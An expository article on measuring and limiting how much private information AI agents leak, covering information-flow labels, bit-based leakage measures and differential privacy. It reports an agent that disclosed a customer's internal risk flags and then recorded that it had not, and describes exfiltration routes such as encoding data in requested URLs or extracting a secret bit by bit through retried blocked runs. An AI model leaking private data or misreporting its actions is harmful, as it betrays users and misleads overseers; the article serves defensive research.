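# Leakage budgets for AI agents: measuring and limiting how much private information an agent reveals

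## What a leakage budget is and why agents might need one

A leakage budget is a limit on how much private information an AI agent may reveal while it does its work. An agent here means a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can read data, call tools and send messages for a user. Most tasks require the agent to reveal something. To book a doctor's appointment, for example, it has to give the clinic some information about the patient. A system that enforces a leakage budget scores each disclosure by how much it reveals, adds the score to a running total and blocks any disclosure that would push the total over the limit. The scoring methods come from two older fields: quantitative information flow, which measures leaks in bits, and differential privacy, which bounds how much an output can depend on one person's data.

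### The agent and its surroundings

Suppose an assistant holds a user's file, which contains a six-digit door code and one of eight equally likely diagnoses. The user wants the assistant to book a clinic appointment, order medicine from a pharmacy and book a trip through a travel site.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that such an assistant runs. A program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns either a final reply or a request to call a tool, for example to send an email. If the model requests a tool, the program makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final reply. In the basic version of the loop, whatever the agent has read stays in the conversation, so a door code read in the second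 step is still there in the ninth, when the model writes to the travel site.

The trusted boundary contains everyone and everything entitled to see the whole file, namely the user, the device that stores it and the agent. The user has some choice about where to draw this boundary. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent that processes records on a hosted service passes them to another party, so the user must either trust the host or treat it as an outsider. A sink is any party or place outside the boundary that receives something from the agent. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a similarly broad definition, which covers any destination other than the agent and the person whom the data concern. The clinic, the pharmacy and the travel site are sinks, and so is a calendar that colleagues can read.

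A release is one message, tool call or other observable act that reaches a sink. A transcript is everything a given observer sees over the whole interaction, so each observer has a different one. The clinic sees its own correspondence with the agent, while a company with trackers on both the pharmacy's and the travel site's pages sees part of the agent's activity on each.

A filter on the final answer could catch most of a chatbot's disclosures. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, list the other places an agent can leak private information: its queries, the arguments it passes to tools, the notes it stores in memory and the messages it sends to other agents. An assistant that searches a travel site for hotels suitable for people with epilepsy reveals the diagnosis to the site before anyone books a room.

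### Leaks without an attacker

Much of the research on agent security concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes studied data leakage from agents that were not under attack, and Baek, Noh and colleagues reported the results in June 2026 in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

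The institutes designed twelve routine tasks, six each, such as onboarding an employee, handling a refund, booking a flight and writing a public help page. The working files mixed information the agent needed with information it should not pass on. The tasks covered five kinds of failure: not recognising sensitive data, misjudging the audience, breaking a stated policy, handling more data than the task needs, and using sources outside those proper to the task. Each institute built its own test environment and ran three unnamed models ten times on all twelve tasks, for 360 runs per institute. A fourth model played the user and graded each run against yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety. Humans checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the grader on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's.

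No model was reliably both correct and safe. The share of runs that met every criterion varied with the model and with which institute's six tasks it faced, from 16.7% to 58.3% in Singapore's runs and from 15.0% to 35.0% in Korea's. The failure rates overstate leakage, because a run that kept every secret but did the task incorrectly also failed. The share of runs that were fully safe ranged from 36.5% to 100%, with the highest figure from one model on Singapore's tasks. Some failures also involved data that the agent read needlessly and that may never have reached a sink.

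Still, agents leaked data even when they did the task correctly. In a task where a pushy customer asked about a late delivery, two of the three models met every correctness criterion in Singapore's runs but had no fully safe runs. In a refund task, an agent noted in its reasoning that it must not share the customer's internal risk flags, listed them in its message to the customer, and then recorded that it had not revealed them. An earlier round tested other models on eleven tasks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that agents in that round leaked data even when they had explicit guidelines for handling it.

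These results support putting a control outside the model, but they don't yet show a need for a budget. The graders checked only whether forbidden information got out, and a rule that blocks it might be enough.

### Labels, and why a ban is too strict

In computer security, label-based information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries those labels over to anything computed from the data. A policy then permits or blocks each flow by comparing the data's label with the destination's. *SPA* (2026) explains that, for an agent, the labels of everything the model has seen combine into one label for the whole context, and the system checks every later tool call against that label.

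A label can be a list of permitted readers. Suppose only the user may read the door code, but the user, the clinic and the pharmacy may all read the diagnosis. Text that draws on both may go only to readers on both lists, which here means only the user. Once the assistant has read a file containing both, the policy blocks every message it writes to the clinic, even one asking whether Tuesday is free. The policy blocks such harmless messages because nobody can yet trace which inputs shaped which words of a model's output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this an open challenge and concludes that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs.

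Better engineering can ease that problem, for instance by keeping the door code out of the model's context. But the diagnosis has a deeper difficulty, which shows in noninterference, the property that label systems ideally enforce. Noninterference requires that public outputs do not depend on secrets at all. If the secret changes and everything else stays fixed, an outsider must see the same outputs, or, for a system that makes random choices, the same outputs with the same probabilities. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the property in 1982, and researchers at SRI developed it into a foundation for military security policies.

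Noninterference is attainable for agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a version of it for a program that runs agents, including agents that write and execute their own code. Like most such theorems, this one does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a run finishes.

Noninterference would prevent the assistant from choosing a clinic based on the diagnosis. The assistant should book neurology for epilepsy and dermatology for psoriasis, but the clinic sees the booking, so noninterference would require the same booking for all eight diagnoses, or no booking. Costa and colleagues conclude more generally that enforcing noninterference would essentially mean banning every publicly visible tool call after the agent has read anything confidential. Their own system, FIDES, enforces a weaker property that stops direct copying of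 secrets but does not limit what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions.

Label systems handle necessary disclosures through declassification, the deliberate release of information derived from protected data. *Agent libOS* (2026) restates the usual classification of such exceptions by what the system releases, who may release it, where and when. For example, a policy could allow the assistant to tell the clinic which department the user needs, once the user has confirmed the appointment. This may be harmless at a clinic with four broad departments, but at a hospital with a separate unit for each of the eight diseases, it reveals the diagnosis.

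An agent that is allowed to read the payroll and fetch public web pages can encode the payroll in the address it requests. *L3M* (2026) uses this case to show that neither permissions nor caps on calls and bytes limit how much of a particular kind of information the agent reveals. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes replacing hard labels with ones that state how much information an output carries about the labelled input. Using such labels requires a way to calculate that amount.

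### Calculating what a booking reveals

Quantitative information flow treats the secret, the value to be protected, as a random variable because the observer doesn't know it. The prior is the probability the observer assigns to each possible value of the secret before seeing anything. In the example, each diagnosis has a prior probability of 1/8.

The system itself becomes a channel, a table that gives the probability of each output for each value of the secret. Suppose the clinic has four departments and each covers two of the eight diagnoses:

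| Diagnosis | Cardiology | Neurology | Dermatology | Gastroenterology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart failure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Epilepsy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Migraine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Psoriasis | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eczema | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crohn's disease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coeliac disease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 1 because the assistant always books something. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) notes that analysts usually assume the observer knows both this table and the prior. That assumption is realistic here because the clinic knows what its departments treat.

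The observer's probabilities after seeing the output are the posterior. To compute them with Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each entry in the column for the observed output by the prior probability of its row, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. For a neurology booking, the products are 1/8 for epilepsy, 1/8 for migraine and zero for the other rows. They sum to 1/4, so the posterior is 1/2 for epilepsy, 1/2 for migraine and zero for the rest.

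Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so real tables contain fractions. If the assistant wrongly booked cardiology for half of all migraines, the migraine row would read 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0. The joint probability with a neurology booking would still be 1/8 for epilepsy but only 1/16 for migraine, so the posterior after that booking would be 2/3 for epilepsy and 1/3 for migraine. The clinic would therefore be surer of the diagnosis after a neurology booking, even though the assistant was less accurate.

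The unit for such changes is the bit. Singling out one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits, so the diagnosis holds log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the door code, with a million possible values, holds about 19.9. With the original table, a booking cuts the possible diagnoses from eight to two. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the booking has revealed two. The clinic's chance of guessing the diagnosis in one try has risen from 1/8 to 1/2, a factor of four. The base-2 logarithm of that factor is called min-entropy leakage, and here it is also 2 bits. Some authors use natural logarithms and measure in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the diagnosis holds 2.1 nats and the door code 13.8.

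A table for the door code would have a million rows, all identical if the assistant ignores the code when it picks a department. In this notation, noninterference means that all the rows are identical. The same booking therefore satisfies noninterference for the door code but violates it by 2 bits for the diagnosis.

A choice among *N* options reveals at most log₂ *N* bits, whatever the agent read before choosing, so a choice among four outputs reveals at most two bits. *L3M* uses this bound to limit how much information leaves the private side of an agent.

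### The parts of a budget

A leakage budget needs a measure of how much each release leaks. Leakage can be measured in bits, as above, or as privacy loss, which compares how likely an output is under two slightly different datasets. Differential privacy limits this privacy loss.

A leakage budget also needs a composition rule for totalling the leakage from several releases. Suppose the pharmacy order identifies the diagnosis, revealing 3 bits. Adding the 2 bits for the clinic booking gives 5, although the diagnosis contains only 3, so plain addition can overcount. Leaving small leaks out of the total is worse. Garby and colleagues describe a flaw of this kind in CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents. Each run could reveal whether the security policy had blocked it, which is one bit. A single bit would hardly matter, but the surrounding program retried blocked runs without tracking this information,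 so an attacker could extract a whole secret bit by bit, such as the door code in 20 runs.

A leakage budget also needs a stopping rule, which decides what happens when the next release would exceed the limit. The check must come before the release, because nobody can take information back once a recipient has it. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) describes monitors that follow the leakage of a running system and let it continue or abort it. With a limit of 2 bits on the diagnosis and plain addition as the composition rule, the assistant could book the neurology appointment but would then have to stop or ask the user before ordering the medicine.

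A ledger records each release and counts it against the limit, and working ledgers exist. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) tests one in a system where a small local model answers questions about private documents with help from a cloud model. The documents contained a planted code with a million possible values, like the door code. Without a budget, the combined system revealed the code in response to 46 of 48 questions that tried to extract it. With a budget of either 4 or 16 nats, one version of the system never revealed it. But the whole code contains only 13.8 nats of information, so the 16-nat budget was large enough to let all of it out and did not guarantee that the code would stay secret beyond those 48 questions.

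A leakage budget can track every release correctly and still have a limit that gives no privacy protection. Other budgets fail because the amount of leakage assigned to a release was a guess, because the total left out a repeated leak, or because the agent stopped too late. The limit, the leakage estimates, the running total and the stopping rule each depend on different assumptions about agents and observers, and each needs its own test against what agents do.

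A figure such as "2 bits" means little without four specifications. The first is the secret, because a limit on leaks about the diagnosis doesn't protect the door code. The second is the observer, because a clinic and a pharmacy that compare notes learn more than the clinic alone. The third is the set of channels covered. Costa and colleagues, for example, state that their model excludes timing and the length of network packets. The fourth is how often the guarantee can fail, if it can fail at all. A complete promise to the user might be that the clinic, using the messages and bookings it receives but not their timing, can guess the diagnosis in one try with a probability of at most one half, and that the risk of the system breaking this limit is at most one in a million.

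## Leakage in bits: average uncertainty, guessing probability and worst case

The clinic booking leaks 2 bits about the diagnosis whether the formula measures the clinic's average uncertainty or its chance of guessing correctly. The two formulas agree because the eight diagnoses are equally likely and every booking narrows them to two. With other priors or tables, the results can differ by dozens of bits, so anyone who states a budget in bits has to specify the formula.

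### Average uncertainty

Shannon entropy measures uncertainty as the average number of bits needed to communicate a value with the most efficient code. A value with probability *p* contributes *p* × log₂(1/*p*), and the entropy is the sum of these contributions. Eight equally likely diagnoses contribute 3/8 of a bit each, or 3 bits in all. An uneven prior has less entropy. If half the clinic's patients had migraine and the other seven diagnoses shared the rest equally, the entropy would be 2.4 bits.

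Shannon leakage, or mutual information, is the entropy of the secret before the observer sees the output minus its average entropy afterwards. For the clinic booking, this is 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

By 2009 most researchers in quantitative information flow were settling on this definition. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Geoffrey Smith argued that the definition gives poor security guarantees, because a secret can have high entropy and still be easy to guess. Suppose half of all users choose 123456 as their six-digit door code and the rest choose evenly among the other codes. The code still has 11 bits of entropy, but a burglar who tries 123456 can open half the doors.

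### Guessing in one try

Smith's alternative measures vulnerability, the probability that an observer guesses the secret correctly in one try. Before any output, this equals the largest prior probability. After seeing an output, the observer guesses the value that is now most probable, and the vulnerability is the average success rate of those guesses. It is calculated by multiplying each entry in the table by the prior probability of its row, then adding up the largest product from each column.

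For the department table the largest product in each of the four columns is 1/8. They add up to 1/2, four times the vulnerability before the booking, so the min-entropy leakage is 2 bits. (Min-entropy is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the vulnerability. Here it falls from 3 bits to 1.)

A little randomness makes the measures differ. If the assistant wrongly books cardiology for half of all migraines, the largest product in each column is still 1/8, so the clinic guesses correctly as often as before and the min-entropy leakage stays at 2 bits. The Shannon leakage drops to 1.85 bits.

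Smith constructed two programs for which the gap is very large. Both read a secret of 8*k* bits, where *k* is at least 2 and all values are equally likely. The all-or-nothing program outputs the whole secret if the secret's last three bits are zeros, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise outputs the number 1. The low-bits program always outputs the last *k* + 1 bits of the secret.

| | All-or-nothing program | Low-bits program |
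|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | about *k* + 0.169 bits | *k* + 1 bits |
| Chance of guessing the whole secret | just over 1/8 | 1 in 2^(7*k* − 1) |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 8*k* − 3 bits | *k* + 1 bits |

The all-or-nothing program's Shannon leakage is small because it is an average. Revealing 8*k* bits one time in eight contributes *k* bits, and the uninformative output adds 7/8 × log₂(8/7), or 0.169. For a 64-bit secret, the Shannon leakage is 8.2 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 9 bits for the low-bits program. But an attacker who sees the output has a one in eight chance of guessing the secret with the all-or-nothing program, compared with one in 36 quadrillion with the low-bits program. The min-entropy leakage is 61 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 9 bits for the low-bits program.

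An agent's budget could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an assistant sends the travel site the whole door code whenever the code is a multiple of eight, and a fixed sentence otherwise. Its Shannon leakage is 2.7 bits. A second assistant that always sends the last digit leaks 3.3 bits. A budget of 3 bits of Shannon leakage would permit the first assistant, which reveals one code in eight completely, and block the second, which always leaves 100,000 possible codes. The min-entropy leakage is 16.9 bits for the first and 3.3 bits for the second.

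Shannon entropy does come with guarantees of its own. James Massey showed that the remaining entropy gives a lower bound on the average number of guesses an attacker needs. But that average can stay high while many attacks succeed on the first guess. The assistant that gives away every eighth code lowers a burglar's average from 500,000 guesses to about 383,000, even though one door in eight now opens at the first attempt. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the chance that a single guess is wrong. Smith applied it to a program that reveals 5 bits of a 32-bit secret and got a bound of 81%, but the true chance of error is above 99.999999%. No one can strengthen the inequality much in general, because it is nearly exact for the all-or-nothing program.

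Shannon's measure comes from the study of communication and suits an observer who needs messages to arrive reliably. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) shows that Shannon capacity, the largest Shannon leakage over all priors, describes attackers interested only in what they can reconstruct with near certainty. Other attackers, such as burglars, can profit from a guess that has only a one-in-eight chance of being right.

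### What a number of bits allows

By definition, *L* bits of min-entropy leakage multiply the average probability of guessing correctly in one try by 2^*L*. The size of the increase depends on the initial probability.

| Min-entropy leakage | Average chance of guessing the diagnosis | Average chance of guessing the door code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 12.5% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 bit | 25% | 2 in 1,000,000 |
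| 2 bits | 50% | 4 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 8 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 bits | – | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 16 bits | – | about 1 in 15 |

The rule can also turn an acceptable risk into a leakage limit. If the user accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance that the travel site guesses the door code, the leak can raise the probability from 1 in a million by at most a factor of 100, which is 6.6 bits. This assumes that all codes are equally likely. If one user in a hundred chose 123456, the starting probability would be 1%, and the same 6.6 bits could raise it to 100%.

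An attacker who can guess several times is more likely to succeed, but Smith notes that *m* guesses have at most *m* times the probability of success of one guess. If a burglar has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening a door with one guess, 20 guesses give at most a 1 in 500 chance.

### Attackers who want something else

Vulnerability applies to an attacker who gets one guess, wants the exact secret and values all secrets equally. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) drops these restrictions by using a gain function, a table of how much each guess is worth to the attacker for each value of the secret. A "guess" can be a set of three diagnoses, an approximate value or an action such as refusing someone insurance.

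The rest of the calculation stays the same. The attacker picks the guess with the highest expected gain, first without the output and then with it. The *g*-leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the expected gain with the output, averaged over all outputs, to the expected gain without it. If a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, *g*-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

An attacker may have three tries at the diagnosis. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, define this case by letting the attacker name a set of up to three values, with a gain of 1 if the set contains the secret. Without any information, the attacker succeeds with probability 3/8. After a booking, only two diagnoses remain, so success is certain. The expected gain rises by a factor of 8/3, which is 1.4 bits of leakage. This is less than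 the 2 bits for a single try, even though the attacker now always finds the diagnosis, because three tries were already more likely to succeed before the leak.

Now suppose a correct guess of epilepsy is worth 100 to a data buyer, and a correct guess of any other diagnosis is worth 1. With no information, the buyer's best guess is epilepsy, with an expected gain of 100/8, or 12.5. After a neurology booking, the buyer still guesses epilepsy. After a booking with any of the other three departments, the buyer switches to a diagnosis worth 1. This raises the overall expected gain to 103/8, or 12.9, so the *g*-leakage is only 0.04 bits.

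That low figure is correct for this buyer, even though a neurology booking makes epilepsy four times as likely. The booking hardly helps because the buyer loses nothing by guessing that everyone has epilepsy. If wrong guesses were expensive, the same booking could be very valuable.

### A ceiling for every prior and gain function

A designer rarely knows what an attacker wants or already believes. The capacity theorem gives a ceiling on *g*-leakage that can be calculated without knowing either. The ceiling is found by adding the largest entry from each column of the channel's table and taking the base-2 logarithm of the sum. It holds for every prior and every gain function that gives no guess a negative value, provided the attacker expects some gain from the start. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) calls this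 the "Miracle Theorem".

The largest entry in each column of the department table is 1. These entries sum to 4, so the ceiling is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which applies to both the three-try attacker and the data buyer.

The proof is short. Write π(*x*) for the prior probability of secret *x*, C(*x*, *y*) for the table's entry for secret *x* and output *y*, and g(*w*, *x*) for the value of guess *w* when the secret is *x*. Once the attacker sees output *y*, each guess *w* contributes to the expected gain the sum over all secrets of

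π(*x*) × C(*x*, *y*) × g(*w*, *x*).

Replacing C(*x*, *y*) with the largest entry in column *y* cannot decrease this sum, because the probabilities and gains are nonnegative. That entry is the same for every secret, so it factors out of the sum. The remaining sum is the expected gain of guess *w* without any output, which is at most the expected gain of the attacker's best blind guess. Output *y* therefore contributes at most its column's largest entry times the best blind gain. Summing over all outputs shows that the expected gain after the leak is at most the sum of the column maxima times the expected gain before the leak.

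When all secrets are equally likely, an attacker with one guess reaches the ceiling exactly, so no lower ceiling would hold in every case. The ceiling therefore equals the min-entropy capacity, which is the largest min-entropy leakage over all priors. Issa and colleagues prove that Shannon leakage never exceeds the ceiling either.

If the agent's choices involve no randomness, every column contains a 1 and the sum is the number of possible outputs. Randomness can lower the ceiling, but it also introduces errors. If the assistant booked the right department 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time, the sum would be 2.8 and the ceiling 1.5 bits. That is half a bit lower than without randomness, but three in ten patients would be sent to the wrong department.

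Issa and colleagues derived the same formula from a different definition. They assume that the attacker wants to guess some property that depends on the secret, possibly with randomness, and that the designer doesn't know which property. They define maximal leakage as the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which the output can raise the chance of guessing any such property correctly. They prove that this equals the logarithm of the sum of column maxima, with each maximum taken over the secrets that can occur.

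The uneven clinic shows why such properties matter. Half its patients have migraine, and each other diagnosis has probability 1/14. Before a booking, an observer guesses migraine and is right half the time. Afterwards the average success rate is 5/7, a min-entropy leakage of only 0.5 bits. But suppose the observer wants to know which drug the patient takes. Doctors choose evenly among seven drugs for migraine, and each other disease has one drug of its own. All 14 drugs are then equally likely, and the booking raises the chance of guessing the right one from 1/14 to 4/14, which is the full 2 bits of leakage. Issa and colleagues use the same method in their proof, splitting each likely secret into many equally unlikely pieces.

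A system that limited only the min-entropy leakage about the diagnosis would count this booking as 0.5 bits and miss the larger leak about the drug. Maximal leakage stays at 2 bits even if the designer has misjudged how common migraine is, because the only part of the prior that affects it is which diagnoses are possible. Issa and colleagues also prove that maximal leakage doesn't change if the attacker makes several guesses or sees the output before choosing what to guess. Anything a recipient computes from the output alone has at most the same maximal leakage as the output.

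Applying the theorem requires the table, but nobody has one for a language model that can write any message. Kawamoto and colleagues point out that statistical estimates require a huge number of trial runs when there are many secrets and many possible outputs. Issa and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. The bound is proportional to the number of outputs divided by the logarithm of that number, and inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest secret, which is one in a million for the door code. Designers who can't fill in the table can still limit leakage by capping the number of different outputs, since the sum of column maxima never exceeds that number.

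### When one output reveals everything

All the measures so far average over outputs. Suppose an assistant sends the travel site the whole door code in one run out of a million, chosen at random, and a harmless message in every other run. The column maxima add up to just under 2, so the maximal leakage is just under 1 bit. The 2^*L* rule still holds, since the site's average chance of guessing the code rises from one in a million to just under two in a million, but in the run that sends the code, the site learns it with certainty.

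Issa and colleagues explicitly assume that the designer accepts a revealing output as long as it is rare enough. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that averaged measures can severely underestimate the risk when some outputs are rare but revealing.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, give an example with three equally likely secrets and two channels, each with a maximal leakage of 1 bit. In one channel, every output makes some secret twice as likely. In the other, one of the three outputs reveals the secret completely and occurs one time in six. They suggest that an average guarantee may not be enough in fields such as healthcare.

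Pointwise maximal leakage scores the particular output that the observer received. It is the base-2 logarithm of the largest ratio, across all possible secrets, between a secret's probability after the output and its probability before. The run that sends the door code scores 19.9 bits, and the harmless runs score almost zero. Like maximal leakage, the score limits how much the output can help an attacker with any non-negative gain function.

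A booking can reveal private information without improving an observer's chance of guessing the condition correctly. In the uneven clinic, an observer guesses migraine before the booking and is right half the time. After a dermatology booking, psoriasis and eczema are equally likely, so the best guess is still right half the time, and leakage measured by the chance of a correct guess is zero. But the probability of psoriasis has risen from 1/14 to 1/2, a factor of seven, so the pointwise leakage is 2.8 bits. This exceeds the table's 2-bit ceiling, which holds only for the average.

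The difference between average and worst-case leakage affects what a system can promise its user. When the assistant books cardiology for half of all migraines and all diagnoses are equally likely, the clinic's average chance of guessing the diagnosis is one half. After a neurology booking, which happens three times in sixteen, the chance is two thirds. A promise that the clinic's chance "is at most one half" would be true on average but false for patients booked into neurology.

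A designer might therefore limit how much every possible output can reveal, but this can be too strict. A door keypad has two outputs, accept and reject. Acceptance reveals the whole code to whoever typed it, so judged by its worst output, a keypad is as bad as a note on the door showing the code. Smith makes this point about password checkers to reject an earlier measure based on the worst output. By the average measure, one attempt leaks 1 bit, which matches the small risk that a stranger types the right code on the first try.

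A compromise is to let the limit fail with some small probability, but this guarantee can break when someone processes the output. Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026), in *Information Leakage Envelopes*, describe a secret with four equally likely values and a system with four outputs. Two of the outputs identify the secret and occur 5% of the time each. The other two leak 0.15 bits each, so the system stays within a limit of 0.15 bits nine times out of ten. If a recipient merges each revealing output with one of the others and keeps only the merged result, both merged results leak 0.26 bits. The limit then fails every time, even though merging discards information. They propose using the envelope in the title, which is the highest probability of failure over everything a recipient could compute from the output.

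Maximal leakage gives a rough limit on that probability. The average of 2 raised to the pointwise leakage equals 2 raised to the maximal leakage. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, the pointwise leakage exceeds the maximal leakage by *t* bits or more with probability at most 1/2^*t*. This limit still holds after later processing, because processing cannot increase maximal leakage. Reducing the risk to one in a million requires a *t* of about 20. The limit is therefore weak: with a 2-bit ceiling, it guarantees only that the pointwise leakage stays below 22 bits except with that one-in-a-million risk, and the entire door code contains 19.9 bits. A designer who wants a stronger guarantee about single runs has to show that revealing outputs are rarer than this limit allows or cannot occur.

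### Equal bits, unequal harm

Two bits about the diagnosis give the clinic an even chance of naming it, while two bits about the door code give a burglar only a four-in-a-million chance of guessing it. Because the same number of bits can be serious in one case and trivial in another, a critic could reasonably question how useful the unit is.

Part of the difference comes from the starting probability, which the 2^*L* rule takes into account. But equal leaks about the same secret can also do unequal harm. Smith raises this problem with another pair of programs, adapted here to the door code. One assistant sends the whole code if it ends in 0 and a fixed sentence otherwise. Another always sends the first five digits. Both leak 16.6 bits of min-entropy, and either way a burglar with one try has a 10% chance of getting in.

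Gain functions can tell these leaks apart, because they describe the burglar's situation:

| Burglar's situation | Whole code, one time in ten | First five digits, every time |
|---|---|---|
| One try | succeeds 10% of the time | succeeds 10% of the time |
| Ten tries | succeeds 10% of the time | always succeeds |
| One try, and a wrong code sets off an alarm that costs as much as entry is worth | enters only when sure, 10% of the time | stays away |

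Leaking five digits is much worse for the user if the burglar has ten tries, but occasionally leaking the full code is worse if there is an alarm, because the burglar knows when it is safe to try. Smith concluded that it is hard to say whether the two kinds of leak deserve the same score without further assumptions. A gain function makes those assumptions explicit.

This reply to the critic is limited because *g*-leakage is still a ratio. Alvim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thousand users who each have a random 10-bit password. A program publishes one randomly chosen user's password. This raises an attacker's chance of guessing the entire list from 1 in 2^10000 to 1 in 2^9990, which is still negligible, but it raises the chance of guessing any one user's password from about one in a thousand to certainty. The leakage is exactly 10 bits in both cases, even though each is measured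 with a gain function that fits the attacker's goal.

They therefore also study additive leakage, the attacker's expected gain after the output minus the expected gain before it. For the passwords, this is almost zero in one case and 0.999 in the other. Additive leakage can also handle losses. Suppose an insurer learns which department a patient has booked. Refusing cover to someone with epilepsy saves the insurer 100, refusing anyone else loses 20, and accepting a patient gains nothing. Without the booking, a refusal would lose 5 on average, so the insurer accepts everyone. After a neurology booking, a refusal gains 40 on average. A quarter of patients book neurology, so the leak is worth an average of 10 per patient to the insurer. A ratio can't express this, because the expected gain before the leak is zero, and the capacity theorem doesn't apply, because some gains are negative.

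Differences can also mislead. Alvim and colleagues note that a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, although both are rises of 0.3. To judge a leak, a user needs to know the probability or the expected gain both before and after it.

Additive ceilings can also be harder to compute. For an attacker with one try at the exact secret, Alvim and colleagues prove that finding the largest additive leakage over all priors is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large table. Issa and colleagues give a looser bound that is easier to compute. If the maximal leakage is *L* bits, the chance of guessing any property of the secret in one try rises by at most 1 − 1/2^*L*. For 2 bits, that allows a rise of up to 75 percentage points, twice the 37.5 points that the clinic gains from a booking. Keeping the rise under 7 points for every secret and prior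 would require a ceiling of about 0.1 bits, which is far too little for the assistant to book the right department.

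## Privacy loss: what differential privacy bounds and how it differs from bits

Differential privacy limits how much the probability of any output of a system can change when one person's data changes. If that limit is small, an observer can learn little about that person from the output. The guarantee covers the most revealing output as well as the average one, and it holds whatever the observer believed beforehand.

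### Neighbours, epsilon and delta

Differential privacy compares pairs of datasets, called neighbours, that differ in one person's record. Papers define this difference in two ways. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) defines neighbours as datasets that differ in the value of one entry, while *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2010) defines them as datasets where one has an extra entry. The choice can double the bound on privacy loss, because replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another.

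The privacy loss of an output *y* for neighbours D and D′ is

ln( P(*y* | D) / P(*y* | D′) ).

An output that is twice as likely under D as under D′ has a privacy loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Since the output is random, so is the privacy loss. A system satisfies ε-differential privacy if the loss lies between −ε and ε for every output and every pair of neighbours. Cuff and Yu point out that this limits how much an output can change an observer's odds. If the observer knows every other record and is weighing two possible values for the last one, the output can multiply the odds by at most e^ε.

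Many practical systems can't meet this condition for every output, so a looser version adds a second number, δ. For every set S of outputs, it requires

P(S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(S | D′) + δ.

Roughly, the privacy loss stays within ε except with probability δ. Suppose an assistant sends the travel site the whole door code with probability one in a million, and otherwise sends a fixed message. This assistant satisfies the guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = one in a million. Designers therefore have to choose a δ small enough that they could accept a complete disclosure that often.

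### Randomised response

Suppose a health survey asks a million people whether they have a certain illness. In randomised response, chance determines whether each person answers truthfully or falsely. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes a version in which people answer at random 25% of the time and truthfully otherwise. Half of the random answers happen to be true, so 87.5% of all answers are true. An ill person is therefore seven times as likely to answer "yes" as a healthy one, and ε, the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 1.95.

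To reach a chosen ε, each person tells the truth with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The table shows what one answer reveals. The third column assumes a 1% chance of illness before the answer, and the last two assume a 50% chance.

| ε | Chance of a true answer | Chance of illness after a "yes" | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.0018 bits | 0.07 bits |
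| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 0.16 bits | 0.55 bits |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% | 0.94 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

At ε = 0.1, a single answer provides almost no useful information, but researchers can estimate the rate of illness from a million answers with a standard error of about one percentage point. They do this using the share of people who say yes, which is about 48.0% if 10% of the people are ill and 47.5% if nobody is. With only 100 people, the standard error would be about 100 percentage points.

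Randomised response also explains δ. For a single yes-or-no record, *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) shows that a system with guarantee (ε, δ) reveals no more than a procedure that outputs the true answer and marks it as certain with probability δ, and otherwise uses randomised response at ε.

### The same release in bits and in epsilon

If each person is equally likely to be ill or healthy, the survey at ε = 0.1 leaks 0.0018 bits per person by Shannon's measure, or about 1,800 bits in all. An exact answer to "is this person ill?" leaks at most 1 bit, but its ε is infinite because a "yes" is certain if the person is ill and impossible otherwise.

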